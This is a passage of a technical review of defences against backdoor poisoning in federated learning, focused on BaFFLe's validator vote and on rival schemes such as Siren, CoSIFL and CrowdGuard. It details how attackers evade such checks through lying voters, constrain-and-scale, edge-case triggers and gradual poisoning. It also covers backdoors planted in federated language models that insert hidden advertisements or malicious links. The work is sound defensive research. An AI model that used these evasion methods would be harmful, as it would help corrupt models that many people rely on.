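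Kabir and colleagues tested a more flexible version, in which clients can abstain on individual classes. For each class, a validator calculates how much lower the average loss on its own images is with the model under test than with the old global model. It leaves the entry blank if it has too few images of the class. The server fills the blanks with estimates based on the other entries, discards reports that look like outliers and averages the rest. It then ranks the models by their worst class and keeps the better half.

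This made honest validators agree much more closely. In the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, half of each client's images came from one class. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 when they shared a dominant class and 0.0128 when they did not. The final model was about as good as one trained with every attacker removed.

These results support reporting losses class by class, but every client in that experiment had images of all ten classes, so they provide little evidence about clients with only one or two. Estimating the loss for a missing class also adds no evidence, because the estimate comes from other reports. The scheme also needs several models to rank, while BaFFLe has only one new global model per round. Its server would still need a threshold to decide whether the worst class had deteriorated too much.

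### Better thresholds for each client

BaFFLe's thresholds already differ between clients, but using the mean is strict. With normally distributed values and ten past rounds, Möllering's earlier band would produce false alarms in roughly 10% of clean rounds per validator at two standard deviations and 2% at three. The exact rates depend on how the standard deviation is estimated. Andreina and colleagues did not compare the mean with a more lenient threshold.

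*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* offers a rule that a few extreme values cannot easily distort. It scores each update by its effect on accuracy on a shared set of 1,000 examples, and judges the score by the median of the round's updates and their typical distance from it. The unit of distance is

$$s = 1.4826 \times \text{median of } |g_i - m|$$

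where $g_i$ is the effect of update *i* and *m* is the median effect. The factor makes *s* equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed values. If *s* comes out close to zero, the server uses the ordinary standard deviation or 0.001, whichever is larger. On 1,000 examples, 0.001 corresponds to one changed answer, so the floor prevents the division by zero that could trouble a BaFFLe client with few images.

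A BaFFLe validator could apply the same formula to its own past scores. For the five scores in the earlier example (1.00, 1.10, 0.98, 1.05 and 1.12), the median is 1.05 and *s* is about 0.074, so a threshold 3*s* above the median would be 1.27. The validator would then accept a clean model that scored 1.08, which it would reject if the threshold were the mean, and still reject a poisoned one that scored 1.9. But five scores are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and a higher threshold would also let through weaker signs of a backdoor. The rule was designed for comparing updates at the server, so its effect on BaFFLe's error rates is unknown.

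### Pooling the mistakes instead of the votes

Validators could also report how many mistakes the model makes in each class and let the server add up the counts. A client with no examples of cars would add nothing to the count for cars and would not need to abstain. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the totals.

Pooling clients' error counts reduces noise. Suppose ten clients have 50 cars each, and in a clean round the model's answer changes between right and wrong for 10% of them, equally often in each direction. A single client's error rate for cars typically moves by 4.5 percentage points, but the pooled rate moves by only 1.4. A backdoor that raised the error rate by 4 points would therefore be indistinguishable from noise at a single client but clear in the pooled rate. This assumes that the changes are independent, and pooling would not remove a change that affected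 every client's cars.

In BaFFLe's server-only arrangement, giving the server more data helped on FEMNIST. But on CIFAR-10, a server with as much data as 11 clients still raised more than five times as many false alarms as the clients' vote. A likely reason is that the threshold depends on how much the error rates fluctuate. When they fluctuate less, the threshold is lower, and clean models can still exceed it.

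Pooled counts would therefore need a better threshold too. They would also give a dishonest validator more influence than a single vote does, since it could report any number of mistakes. FLShield limits this influence by discarding unusual reports, but its server has to read each report, so secure aggregation can't be used to hide them. Kabir and colleagues tested averaged reports on blends of updates, and Andreina and colleagues tested votes on the global model, but neither group tested pooled reports on the global model.

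## Malicious voters and stalled training

A quorum can compensate for honest mistakes, but some validators may lie on purpose. They can vote to reject clean models, which blocks training, or to accept poisoned ones, which helps a backdoor get through. Raising the quorum makes it harder for malicious validators to block clean models but easier for them to protect poisoned ones. None of BaFFLe's published experiments included lying validators, so any estimate of how many it can tolerate has to come from arithmetic.

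### Which quorums are safe

Suppose *m* of the *n* validators are malicious. Let *a* be the share of honest validators who wrongly reject a clean model, and *b* the share who miss a poisoned one.

When the model is clean, the liars can all vote to reject it, and some honest validators will join them by mistake. That makes *m* + *a*(*n* − *m*) votes against it, and the quorum has to be higher. When the model is poisoned, the liars all vote to accept it, so only the honest validators who notice the attack vote against it. There are (1 − *b*)(*n* − *m*) of them, and the quorum can't be higher than that. A safe quorum *q* therefore satisfies

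$$m + a(n-m) < q \le (1-b)(n-m)$$

There is room for such a quorum only if the left side is smaller than the right, which means

$$m < \frac{1-a-b}{2-a-b}\, n$$

If honest validators never err, the vote can withstand liars as long as they make up less than half of the validators. Honest mistakes lower this limit quickly. With ten validators, *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.4, the formula gives a limit of 3.1 liars. With two liars, the quorum must be above 3.2 and no higher than 4.8, so it has to be four. With three liars, it must be above 4.05 and no higher than 4.2, so no whole-number quorum works.

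### BaFFLe's estimate

Andreina and colleagues estimate that a vote among ten validators can tolerate fewer than 3.75 malicious ones if 40% of the honest validators are wrong, and fewer than 3.33 if half are wrong. The figure of one half comes from their tests of adaptive attacks, in which at least five of the ten validators detected most of the poisoned models.

Both limits follow from the formula above with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.4 or 0.5, so they assume that honest validators miss some attacks but never reject a clean model. BaFFLe's false alarms on CIFAR-10 show that honest validators at least occasionally reject clean models. If they were wrong about 40% of clean models as well as 40% of poisoned ones, the limit would fall from 3.75 to 1.67, which allows only one liar among ten validators. If they were wrong half the time about both, no quorum would work even without liars.

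The limit of 3.33 is also too high because a quorum has to be a whole number. When *b* = 0.5, three liars would require a quorum of more than 3 but no more than 3.5. No whole number fits that range, so the real limit is two liars.

Andreina and colleagues use the symbol ρ inconsistently. They introduce it as the share of honest validators who judge wrongly, but their recommended quorum of ρ(*n* − *m*) makes sense only if ρ is the share who judge correctly. When they calculate the limits of 3.75 and 3.33, ρ is again the share who are wrong. Using the wrong meaning in the quorum formula can set the quorum too low. Suppose that three of ten validators are malicious and 40% of the honest ones judge wrongly. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives 2.8, which rounds to a quorum of three, so the three malicious validators could reject every model by themselves. Putting in 0.6 gives 4.2, or a quorum of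 four.

Even a quorum of four is lower than the five to seven that Andreina and colleagues recommend based on experiments without liars. With a quorum of five and *b* = 0.4, the honest validators can be expected to outvote only one liar. With *b* = 0.5, they can't be expected to outvote any. But on CIFAR-10, BaFFLe missed almost no ordinary attacks with a quorum of seven, so at least seven of the ten validators usually noticed them. If 70% of honest validators notice an attack, they can be expected to outvote two liars with a quorum of five.

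### How liars change the error rates

The condition for a safe quorum treats *a* and *b* as fixed shares, but the number of honest mistakes varies from round to round. The next table accounts for this variation, using ten validators and a quorum of five. Each honest validator independently rejects 15% of clean models and 60% of poisoned ones. The liars vote to reject every clean model and accept every poisoned one.

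| Liars among ten validators | Clean rounds rejected | Poisoned rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 83% |
| 1 | 3% | 73% |
| 2 | 11% | 59% |
| 3 | 28% | 42% |
| 4 | 62% | 23% |

Three lying validators raise the false rejection rate from about 1% to 28%, because only two of the seven honest validators have to make a mistake for a good model to be rejected. When the model is poisoned, the same three can stay silent, so five of the seven honest validators have to notice the attack, and the detection rate falls from 83% to 42%.

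A quorum that meets the condition can still perform badly. With these error rates and two malicious voters, four is the only safe quorum. It would detect 83% of poisoned models, but the malicious voters could cause 34% of clean models to be rejected.

The server draws new validators each round, so the number of liars among them varies. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and lie whenever the server picks them, a server using a quorum of five would reject about 6% of clean models and 72% of poisoned ones, averaged over all possible draws. With 20 malicious clients, the figures would be 18% and 57%.

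A larger panel makes these swings smaller. With 100 validators, 20 of whom lie, and a quorum of 40, the server would reject about 1% of clean models and 97% of poisoned ones. But this calculation assumes that honest validators err independently, and validators with similar data probably don't. At 200 MB each, 100 uncompressed histories would also total 20 GB per round.

Phones that lose their connection make the problem worse. BaFFLe can count a missing answer as a vote to accept, so an honest validator who goes offline during a vote on a poisoned model has the same effect as a malicious one who votes to accept it. Counting missing answers as rejections would be even worse, because a few phones going offline could then block a clean model.

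The server can link each vote to a client, so it could record which clients often disagree with the outcome. CrowdGuard does something similar within a single round by grouping clients with similar lists of votes. In BaFFLe, a validator sends only one bit, and with 100 clients and ten validators per round, each client votes only about once in ten rounds. A useful record would therefore take a long time to build, and it might make honest clients with unusual data look malicious.

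### Stalling training without a false vote

An attacker can stall training in BaFFLe even if every validator is honest and never makes a mistake. A malicious contributor only has to submit an update that damages the global model. The validators correctly reject the damaged model, and the server discards the honest updates along with the bad one. This is easier than planting a backdoor because the attacker doesn't need to hide the damage.

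If a share *p* of a large pool of clients is malicious and ten clients contribute to each round, the share of rounds with at least one attacker is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

With 10% malicious clients, about 65% of rounds include at least one of them. If every attacker poisons its update and the validators detect every attack, the server keeps only 35% of rounds, and training takes nearly three times as long. With 20% malicious clients, it keeps 11%, and training takes more than nine times as long. Better detection doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect detector discards every attacked round. A weaker detector discards fewer rounds but accepts some of the poisoned models.

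BaFFLe saves a message by merging the vote with the next round's training, but each rejection then wastes two rounds, which makes it easier for an attacker to stall training. With 10% malicious clients and perfect detection, the server would accept a new model about once every 4.7 rounds, compared with once every 2.9 rounds if the vote were separate.

Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. In rounds of 6,500 phones, as for Google's Japanese keyboard, only about one round in 670 would have no attacker if one phone in 1,000 were malicious. But a single phone would have to enlarge its update enormously to visibly change such a large average. Limiting the size of updates would therefore help, and *VeilFL* shows that servers can enforce a limit without reading the updates.

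Schemes that test each update separately avoid this problem because they discard only the attacker's update. BaFFLe's server can't test updates separately, but it knows which clients contributed to each rejected round, even with secure aggregation. It could use this information to look for suspects over time.

For example, suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious and poison every round they join. An honest client will share about 63% of its rounds with at least one of them. After each client has contributed to ten rounds, the server will have rejected all ten for every attacker, but for only about 1% of honest clients. The server could then exclude every client with no accepted rounds and lose only about one honest client.

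BaFFLe has no such rule, and attackers could weaken one if it were added. If each attacker poisoned only half of the rounds it took part in, together they would still spoil about 40% of all rounds, but some of their contributions would be in accepted models. The server would then need a much longer record to tell them from unlucky honest clients. Malicious validators could also frame a contributor by voting to reject the rounds it took part in.

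### Letting the server investigate alarms

The server can also limit the power of lying clients by treating a client's verdict as a reason to investigate instead of a vote. *Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme in which any client can raise an alarm, and the server then uses its own data to decide which clients to believe.

Each client sets aside a small part of its data for testing and keeps the model it trained in the previous round. When a new global model arrives, the client compares the two models' accuracy on the test data. Under the published rule, the client raises an alarm unless the global model is more accurate by at least a set margin, which was four percentage points in the experiments. This is strict because, late in training, a good global model may be only slightly better than a client's own. A client that raises an alarm continues training from its own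 model instead of the global one.

If nobody raises an alarm, the server averages all the updates. If anyone does, it reconstructs the clients' models from their updates and tests them on a small trusted dataset, which had 100 images in the experiments. It starts with the clients that raised the alarm. It treats two models as similar if their accuracies differ by less than ten percentage points.

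| Result of the server's test | Clients it trusts | Model it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming clients' models are similar, and the best silent client's model is about as good or better | Silent clients whose models are close to the best silent one | Current global model |
| Alarming clients' models are similar, and the best silent client's model is clearly worse | All alarming clients | Previous global model |
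| Alarming clients' models differ widely | Alarming clients whose models are close to the best one | Previous global model |

For example, if the best model from a client that raised an alarm scores 85% and the best from a silent client scores 60%, the server treats the silent clients as malicious. If the best silent client's model scores 82% instead, the server dismisses the alarm as false. The server also treats a client as malicious if its update points more than 90 degrees away from the most accurate client's update.

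The server counts how often it judges each client to be malicious. Once the count passes a threshold, it stops accepting that client's updates. Guo and colleagues found that this penalty sometimes hit honest clients, so they made the server lower a banned client's count each time it judges the client to be honest. The client can return when its count falls below the threshold.

Guo and colleagues tested Siren with 10, 50 and 200 clients. In one attack, malicious clients reversed their honest updates and made them four times as large. In another, they trained on images with systematically wrong labels. With ten clients, four of them malicious, and IID data from Fashion-MNIST, Siren's global model reached 90.9% accuracy under the reversed updates and 90.6% under the wrong labels, compared with 91.5% without an attack. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached about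 88% under both attacks. On non-IID data, Siren's model reached 88.9% under the reversed updates and 89.9% under the wrong labels, compared with 90.5% without an attack.

Siren also worked when eight of the ten clients were malicious, keeping accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at 84% or higher. The server uses its trusted images to determine which clients are right, so Siren doesn't need an honest majority, as a vote would. On CIFAR-10, the small network's accuracy fell from 55.3% without an attack to 45.5% when 80% of the clients reversed their updates. Much of that loss may be unavoidable, since only two honest clients were left to supply data.

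In another test, the server ran without a defence for ten rounds while four of ten clients attacked. Once switched on, Siren repaired the model, but Krum and the median did not. BaFFLe has no comparable way to recover, because it would use the damaged models as the standard for later ones.

These results mostly concern attacks that ruin the model, which are easy to detect from its overall accuracy. They provide less evidence about false alarms, even though Guo and colleagues designed the server's checks to handle them. All three attacks in the evaluation work through the updates, and none consists of clients raising false alarms about a good model.

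The published rules appear to allow such an attack. Suppose that two of ten clients are malicious and the global model is clean. One malicious client trains honestly and its model scores 85%, while the other submits a ruined model that scores 10%. Both raise a false alarm, and the eight honest clients raise none. Because the models of the two clients that raised alarms differ widely, the server treats the global model as poisoned. It reverts to the previous global model, keeps the first malicious client's update and ignores all eight honest clients. The penalty should eventually ban the client with the ruined model, but the two malicious clients could take turns submitting one.

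The server also discards the update of an honest client that raises an alarm by mistake. If the client's model is no better than the silent clients' models, the server treats the alarm as deliberately false. This is harsh on clients with unusual data, which are most likely to find a clean global model worse than their own.

Subtle backdoors pose a different problem for Siren, because a backdoored model can be as accurate as an honest one on 100 ordinary images. If an honest client raised an alarm about such a model while the attackers stayed silent, the server could find the attackers' models just as accurate, dismiss the alarm and discard the honest client's update. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Siren stopped a targeted attack meant to make the model misclassify chosen examples, but that attack used enlarged updates, which may have made it easier to detect.

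Siren's server also has to read individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. *Siren+*, a later paper by the same group (Guo, Wang and colleagues), combines the alarms with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide details of the training data.

### Paying clients for accurate alarms

Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *CoSIFL*, keep the system of alarms but pay clients to raise them honestly. A client's share of the total reward, *R*, is

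$$\frac{\alpha_k \gamma_k B_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j \gamma_j B_j}\, R$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how closely client *k*'s data resemble the overall data, $\gamma_k$ is the accuracy of its alarms and $B_k$ is the number of examples it uses in each training step. Suppose two clients differ only in the accuracy of their alarms, which is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. If they share a reward of 150, they receive 90 and 60.

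This gives honest clients a reason to test carefully. It is less likely to stop an attacker, who may value a successful backdoor more than the payment. An attacker could also build up a good record by reporting truthfully for many rounds, then lie only when it mattered. Calculating $\gamma_k$ requires knowing which alarms were correct, but Xie and colleagues don't explain how the server would determine this. If the server relied on its own rulings, a liar who fooled it would also be paid for accuracy.

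The client's rule is more lenient than Siren's. A client raises an alarm only if the global model is less accurate than its own model by more than a set fraction. With a fraction of 5%, for example, a client whose own model scores 80% would accept any global model that scores at least 76%.

The server then compares the clients that raised an alarm with those that stayed silent, much as in Siren. It can temporarily ban clients for repeated false alarms and readmit them later. Xie and colleagues don't specify what data the server uses for the comparison, and without trusted examples it has no independent way to tell which clients are right. The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when the models of the clients that raised an alarm differ widely. In the text, the server keeps only the clients close to the best one, but in the algorithm it keeps all of them, which would let a lying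 client raise an alarm and have a ruined update included in the average.

Xie and colleagues tested CoSIFL on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10%, 40% or 80% malicious clients. They report that it resisted reversed updates, wrong labels and adaptive attacks better than Siren+, Krum and three other methods. However, they made the data more uneven as they added attackers, from IID data with 10% malicious clients to strongly non-IID data with 80%, so the two effects can't be separated. Their mathematical argument that training converges applies only when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so it doesn't cover the tests with 80%.

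In a test with ten clients, only one of them malicious, CoSIFL also recovered from ten undefended rounds and reached about 90% accuracy by round 50. Siren+ recovered more slowly. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to CoSIFL's payments to clients, but their simulation assumes how clients respond to payments rather than testing it.

### A dishonest server

Siren and CoSIFL reduce the power of lying clients by giving more power to the server, which makes the server's honesty more important. In BaFFLe, a dishonest server could wait for the clients to approve a model and then alter it before release, without having to manipulate the vote.

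In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a dishonest server that adds a backdoor to a finished federated language model just before release. The models answer medical, legal and mental-health questions, and the backdoor makes them include a hidden advertisement in their answers to certain questions. They point out that secure aggregation does not stop the server from changing the model. Clients can use cryptographic protocols to verify the server's arithmetic, but these require a lot of computation for models with billions of weights.

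Zhu and colleagues also tested a check that takes less computation and that clients can run themselves. Each client saves the global models it receives during training and measures how far the weights in the first five and last five layers move from one model to the next. It then samples 20 past changes and flags a new model if the latest change falls outside their range.

For one medical dataset, the average past change was 0.144 and the server's final change was 0.419, or 2.9 times as large. For a mental-health dataset, the figures were 0.152 and 0.386, or about 2.5 times as large. The check would have exposed this server. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a server that knew about the check could limit its final change, or make some earlier changes larger so that the last one looked normal. They give no false-alarm rate for honest servers.

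BaFFLe's validators already receive a series of past models and could run the same check with little extra work. But they get those models from the server, which could alter them if it were dishonest. The server could make this harder by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each accepted model when it is first released. Clients could then check that they had all received the same history and that the released model was the one the validators had approved. The server could still add a backdoor before the vote, but the altered model would then have to pass the validators' checks.

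## Backdoors that barely change per-class error rates

Honest validators with well-chosen thresholds can still miss a backdoor, because BaFFLe's test detects only changes in the model's predictions on their own images, few if any of which contain the attacker's trigger. The test therefore works only if planting a backdoor also changes predictions on clean data that the attacker has never seen. Andreina and colleagues argue that it usually does, but Rieger and colleagues, who designed CrowdGuard, reply that a competent attacker will preserve those predictions.

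### Must a backdoor have side effects?

Rieger and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a formula. Let *G* be the model that honest training would have produced, $G_*$ the poisoned model, $X^*$ the set of inputs that trigger the backdoor and $y_t$ the attacker's label. The attacker wants

$$f(x, G_*) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } x \in X^* \\ f(x, G) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model that satisfied this formula exactly would have the same error rates as a clean model on every validator's clean images, so BaFFLe could not detect it. But the formula describes the attacker's goal, which training may not reach. To make a network classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, the attacker has to change weights that also process other cars. Andreina and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate of one or a few classes. The attacker can correct such mistakes only on images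 it has.

This argument has a gap because an attacker can limit the side effects on other clients' images without seeing them. If the poisoned model's weights stay close to the old global model's, it should give mostly the same answers on everyone's data. Constrain-and-scale, a stealthier form of model replacement from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, trains the poisoned model to resemble an honest one while it learns the backdoor. Rieger and colleagues tried two such disguises against CrowdGuard. One kept the weights close to the global model's, and the other imitated the layer outputs of an honestly trained model. Keeping the weights close made the poisoned models harder to identify, but CrowdGuard still caught them, and an attacker who took the disguise too far could no longer plant an effective backdoor.

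Rieger and colleagues say CrowdGuard resists such attackers mainly because they cannot adapt to other clients' data, which is also BaFFLe's argument. The two papers disagree about where a backdoor's traces appear. Suppose a model's confidence that a picture shows a car falls from 95% to 70%, and its confidence in "bird" rises to 30%. The label is still "car", so a BaFFLe validator records no change, but a test of the hidden layers might detect one. A backdoor could therefore disturb how the model processes unseen data without changing many of its answers.

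### BaFFLe's test against an informed attacker

Andreina and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who knew the detection method, the look-back window and the quorum. The attacker adjusted the striped-wall backdoor so that the model mislabelled only the backdoor images in the attacker's own dataset. The attacker then ran BaFFLe's check on that dataset and submitted only updates that passed. The table shows the share of these adaptive attacks that BaFFLe missed.

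| Server's share of the data | Clients alone | Server alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

Every figure is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests about nine attacks per split. With nine attacks and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 28%. Pooling the three splits gives 27 attacks and lowers the bound for the combined vote to about 11%.

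Andreina and colleagues write that BaFFLe detected between 95% and 100% of the adaptive attacks. Some individual results fall below that range. The clients alone caught 88.9% in one split, and the server alone caught 66.7% in two. The range may refer to totals across the splits. If there were nine attacks per split, the clients alone caught 26 of 27, or 96.3%, and the combined vote caught all 27.

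Adapting the attack did not help against the clients, who missed one in 27 of the adaptive attacks and one in 27 of the ordinary ones. The server alone missed six adaptive attacks and no ordinary ones. This fits the view that attacks are less likely to evade tests on many private datasets than a test on one. The evidence is thin, however, because if the tests were independent, a gap as wide as one miss against six on the adaptive attacks would arise by chance about one time in ten.

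The server's misses also weaken BaFFLe's argument, because the attacker had not seen the server's data either. With 10% of the dataset, about 5,000 images, the server still missed a third of the attacks. An update that looked harmless on the attacker's few hundred images sometimes looked harmless on thousands of others too. The attacker's ignorance of the clients' data therefore cannot fully explain why the clients did better. Having ten separate thresholds may have helped, and so may the clients' uneven data.

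The attacker in this test controlled only one of the 100 clients. A stronger attacker who controlled ten would have more data to check against, about as many images as the server had in the 10% split. The description of the adaptive attack also mentions only the mislabelled images, not any attempt to keep the poisoned model's weights close to the old ones.

### CrowdGuard's retest of BaFFLe

Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe against the constrain-and-scale attack on CIFAR-10. They started from a model that had trained for 100 rounds, gave BaFFLe 30 rounds without attacks to build its history, and then attacked. The backdoor reached 80% accuracy. In the same setting, CrowdGuard rejected every poisoned model, accepted every benign one, and kept backdoor accuracy at zero.

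They blame BaFFLe's reliance on the model's final answers, which an attacker will always try to make inconspicuous. That is plausible, but they do not report how much the poisoned models changed the error rates on the validators' data, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also leave out most of the settings needed to interpret the result:

- the number of validators, the quorum and the look-back window
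- whether the server had a vote
- how many contributors were malicious, and whether they lied when voting
- how the data differed between clients
- how many rounds the attackers poisoned, and how many times the experimenters repeated the test
- the model's accuracy, and how often BaFFLe rejected clean rounds

The share of malicious clients could matter a great deal. In CrowdGuard's standard test, nine of 20 clients are malicious. If all 20 voted and those nine lied, a safe quorum for BaFFLe would be ten or 11, so at least ten of the 11 honest validators would have to notice the attack. Each client in that test also has images of only one class, and BaFFLe's designers never tried it on data that uneven. The paper doesn't specify the conditions of the retest, which may have been milder.

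The model was also far less mature than BaFFLe requires. Thirty clean rounds are enough to fill a window of 20, but error rates still vary widely then, which makes a poisoned model harder to spot. Constrain-and-scale can therefore get past BaFFLe in an immature model, but nobody has shown whether it can in a mature one. In a different test, with IID data and 8 of the 20 clients malicious, *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* found that attacks on a model protected by BaFFLe succeeded at most 9.7% of the time.

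### The smallest change a vote can detect

Even if every backdoor has side effects, they may be too small for validators to notice. In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 experiments, validators had roughly 50 images of cars each on average. If a backdoor makes the model mislabel an extra 1% of ordinary cars, a validator with 50 such images has about a 60% chance of seeing no new mistakes, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

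Clean rounds also produce new mistakes, so seeing one is not enough to identify a backdoor. Suppose again that a clean round changes whether the model is right for 10% of cars, equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and that each of ten validators sets a threshold that wrongly rejects 20% of clean models. With a quorum of five, the server discards 3.3% of clean rounds. The table shows roughly how often the vote would detect a backdoor that raised the error rate for cars. The last column shows how often the server would detect it, at the same false-alarm rate, if it added up the validators' mistake counts instead of their votes.

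| Rise in the error rate for cars | Detected by votes | Detected by pooled mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 4% | 4% |
| 1 point | 10% | 13% |
| 2 points | 24% | 33% |
| 4 points | 67% | 84% |
| 8 points | over 99% | over 99% |

The ten validators have 500 cars between them, but their votes detect a four-point rise only about as well as pooling the mistakes on 330 cars would. Voting discards the rest of the information because a validator who sees a large increase in mistakes gets one vote, the same as a validator who sees an increase just over the threshold.

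Pooling cannot make the test reliable when a backdoor's side effects are very small. Without side effects, the striped-wall backdoor would raise the error rate for cars by only 0.2 points. The number of images needed grows with the inverse square of the change. To detect a 0.2-point rise as reliably as they can detect a four-point rise with 500 car images, the validators would need 400 times as many, or 200,000, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000.

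This calculation covers only one class, but BaFFLe's test combines 20 error variations. Side effects spread over several classes would be easier to detect, but random changes in unaffected classes would make a change in a single class harder to detect. Either way, the side effects were probably large, since BaFFLe caught nearly every ordinary attack. Model replacement could plausibly cause such large effects, but an attack that changes the model only slightly is less likely to.

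### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied what they called edge-case backdoors, which are triggered by inputs that seem easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. They planted these backdoors in models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis.

They also proved two general results. First, a model robust to backdoors would also have to be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a clean model. They described such robustness as a major open problem in itself. Second, a defender is unlikely to detect backdoors in general within a feasible amount of computing time, or by looking only at a model's outputs and how they respond to small changes. BaFFLe's validators use even less information, only the labels. These results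 make it unlikely that any test can guarantee catching every backdoor, but a test could still catch most of those that attackers plant in practice.

The striped-wall backdoor also depends on rare pictures, but those pictures show cars, so teaching a model to call them birds may affect how it classifies other cars. Edge-case inputs may have much less in common with the validators' images, so a backdoor that uses them could have smaller side effects. Andreina and colleagues did not test BaFFLe on such inputs.

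In a 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, edge-case backdoors succeeded against plain averaging 91.6% of the time on handwritten characters and 46.6% on CIFAR-10. On the handwriting task, edge-case attacks were harder to detect than fixed trigger patterns, even for detectors that could read every update. DeepSight, which checks each client's model for signs of backdoor training, caught 57% of the edge-case updates and 94% of the fixed-pattern ones. A variant of Krum caught 2% of the edge-case updates and 26% of the fixed-pattern ones.

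The aggregation rule Robust Learning Rate reduced the edge-case attack's success on handwriting to zero. But in a test without attackers, main-task accuracy was only 27.9% with this rule, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging.

An edge-case backdoor can also last a long time. On handwriting data, it kept working more than half the time for 198 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 48 rounds for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10 the fixed pattern lasted much longer, so durability depends on the task. If BaFFLe misses a backdoor that persists, it can't catch it in later rounds, because its validators check only for new changes.

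### Gradual poisoning

An attacker can also keep side effects small by spreading the backdoor over many rounds. Suppose a complete backdoor would raise the error rate for cars from 10% to 20%, and the attacker builds it up evenly over 100 rounds. Each round adds 0.1 percentage points, so a validator with 50 cars would see about one extra mistake every 20 rounds.

Each accepted model then enters the history. BaFFLe compares changes in error rates, not the rates themselves, so another rise of 0.1 points looks like those the validators have already accepted. The error rate could double through such small rises without any single round standing out.

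Validators could guard against this by also comparing each new model with one fixed earlier model. After 100 rounds, the same attack would add about five mistakes among a validator's 50 cars. But honest training also changes a model over 100 rounds, and Andreina and colleagues warn that comparison with old models can make a clean one look suspicious. They did not test a fixed reference or a gradual attack.

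Gradual attacks work well against other defences. Dao and colleagues found that the 300-round attacks that defeated the trimmed mean also defeated the median. Under plain averaging, a fixed trigger pattern succeeded 58.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training images, and Dao and colleagues explain that this share is low enough to make the malicious updates only subtly different from the global model. BaFFLe's validators would see those differences only after the server had averaged the malicious updates with honest ones.

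The server's learning rate affects how gradual the attack is. When the server moved a tenth of the way toward the average each round, the backdoor took longer to develop but also lasted longer after the attack ended. Smaller steps would presumably also make each change harder for validators to detect. Dao and colleagues recommend a learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

Bouchiha and colleagues describe how a defence can fail in networks without a server, where clients compare their neighbours' models with their own. As poisoned models spread, they contaminate a client's own model, and further poisoned models start to look normal. In one test, a defence called SPP held attack success to around 20% with a central server, but the attack succeeded almost every time without one. Contamination was not the only cause, because each client also sees only a few neighbours, which makes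 outliers harder to recognise. BaFFLe's server would avoid the limited view, but its model history could still be contaminated.

### Tasks without classes

BaFFLe's test needs a fixed list of classes, which a language model that writes free text doesn't have. Validators would need another measure, such as average loss or the share of questions the model answers correctly, but backdoors can leave these almost unchanged too.

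Dao and colleagues trained a word predictor on Reddit posts and planted a backdoor that made it complete a particular phrase with a word the attacker chose. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack ended, and had little effect on ordinary predictions. In a second task, classifying tweets as positive or negative, main-task accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then recovered while the attack continued. This drop gives some support to the claim in BaFFLe that planting a backdoor has side effects, and it suggests that the first poisoned round is the best time to look for them. However, the dataset contained about 1.6 million tweets from 660,000 clients, so ten validators would have about 24 tweets between them, too few to reveal a 3% drop.

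In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in federated instruction tuning, in which organisations jointly train a large language model to follow instructions. All the clients were honest, but outside users had poisoned 10% of the examples each client collected. When a question contained the trigger, the backdoor made the model include a misleading sentence with a malicious link in its answer. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

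Their own defence, ProtegoFed, has clients look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. It found between 92% and 100% of them in the main tests and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. A backdoor can have little effect on ordinary answers, as a comparison of models trained with and without this filter shows. On one set of questions, the backdoored model gave the exact right answer 74.55% of the time and the filtered model 75.05%. The two differed by less than one percentage point in ten of the 16 combinations, and the largest gap was four points. Filtering sometimes removed clean examples too, so the backdoor may not account for the whole difference.

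If poisoned data reaches honest clients, every round is poisoned from the start, so the validators never have a clean history. Their own test data may also contain poisoned examples with the attacker's labels. A backdoored model would score better on those examples than a clean one, so honest validators could vote to accept it.

### Newer attacks and the missing test

Attacks have become more effective since Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe. In 2026, Bouchiha and colleagues benchmarked attacks against 13 defences in networks of 20 clients, 15% of them malicious. They compared IBA and A3FL, which adjust the trigger to suit the model, with Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack that makes a fixed backdoor harder for honest training to erase. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the worst-affected honest client, averaged over the defences on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

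| Attack | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| IBA | 57% | 74% |
| A3FL | 33% | 52% |
| Neurotoxin | 22% | 35% |

IBA's success depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against every defence, but on traffic signs with IID data, six of the 13 defences kept its success rate below 10%.

Some attacks are less effective than published results suggest. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's official code allowed triggers with impossible pixel values, and that correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. A3FL still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging in their tests on CIFAR-10.

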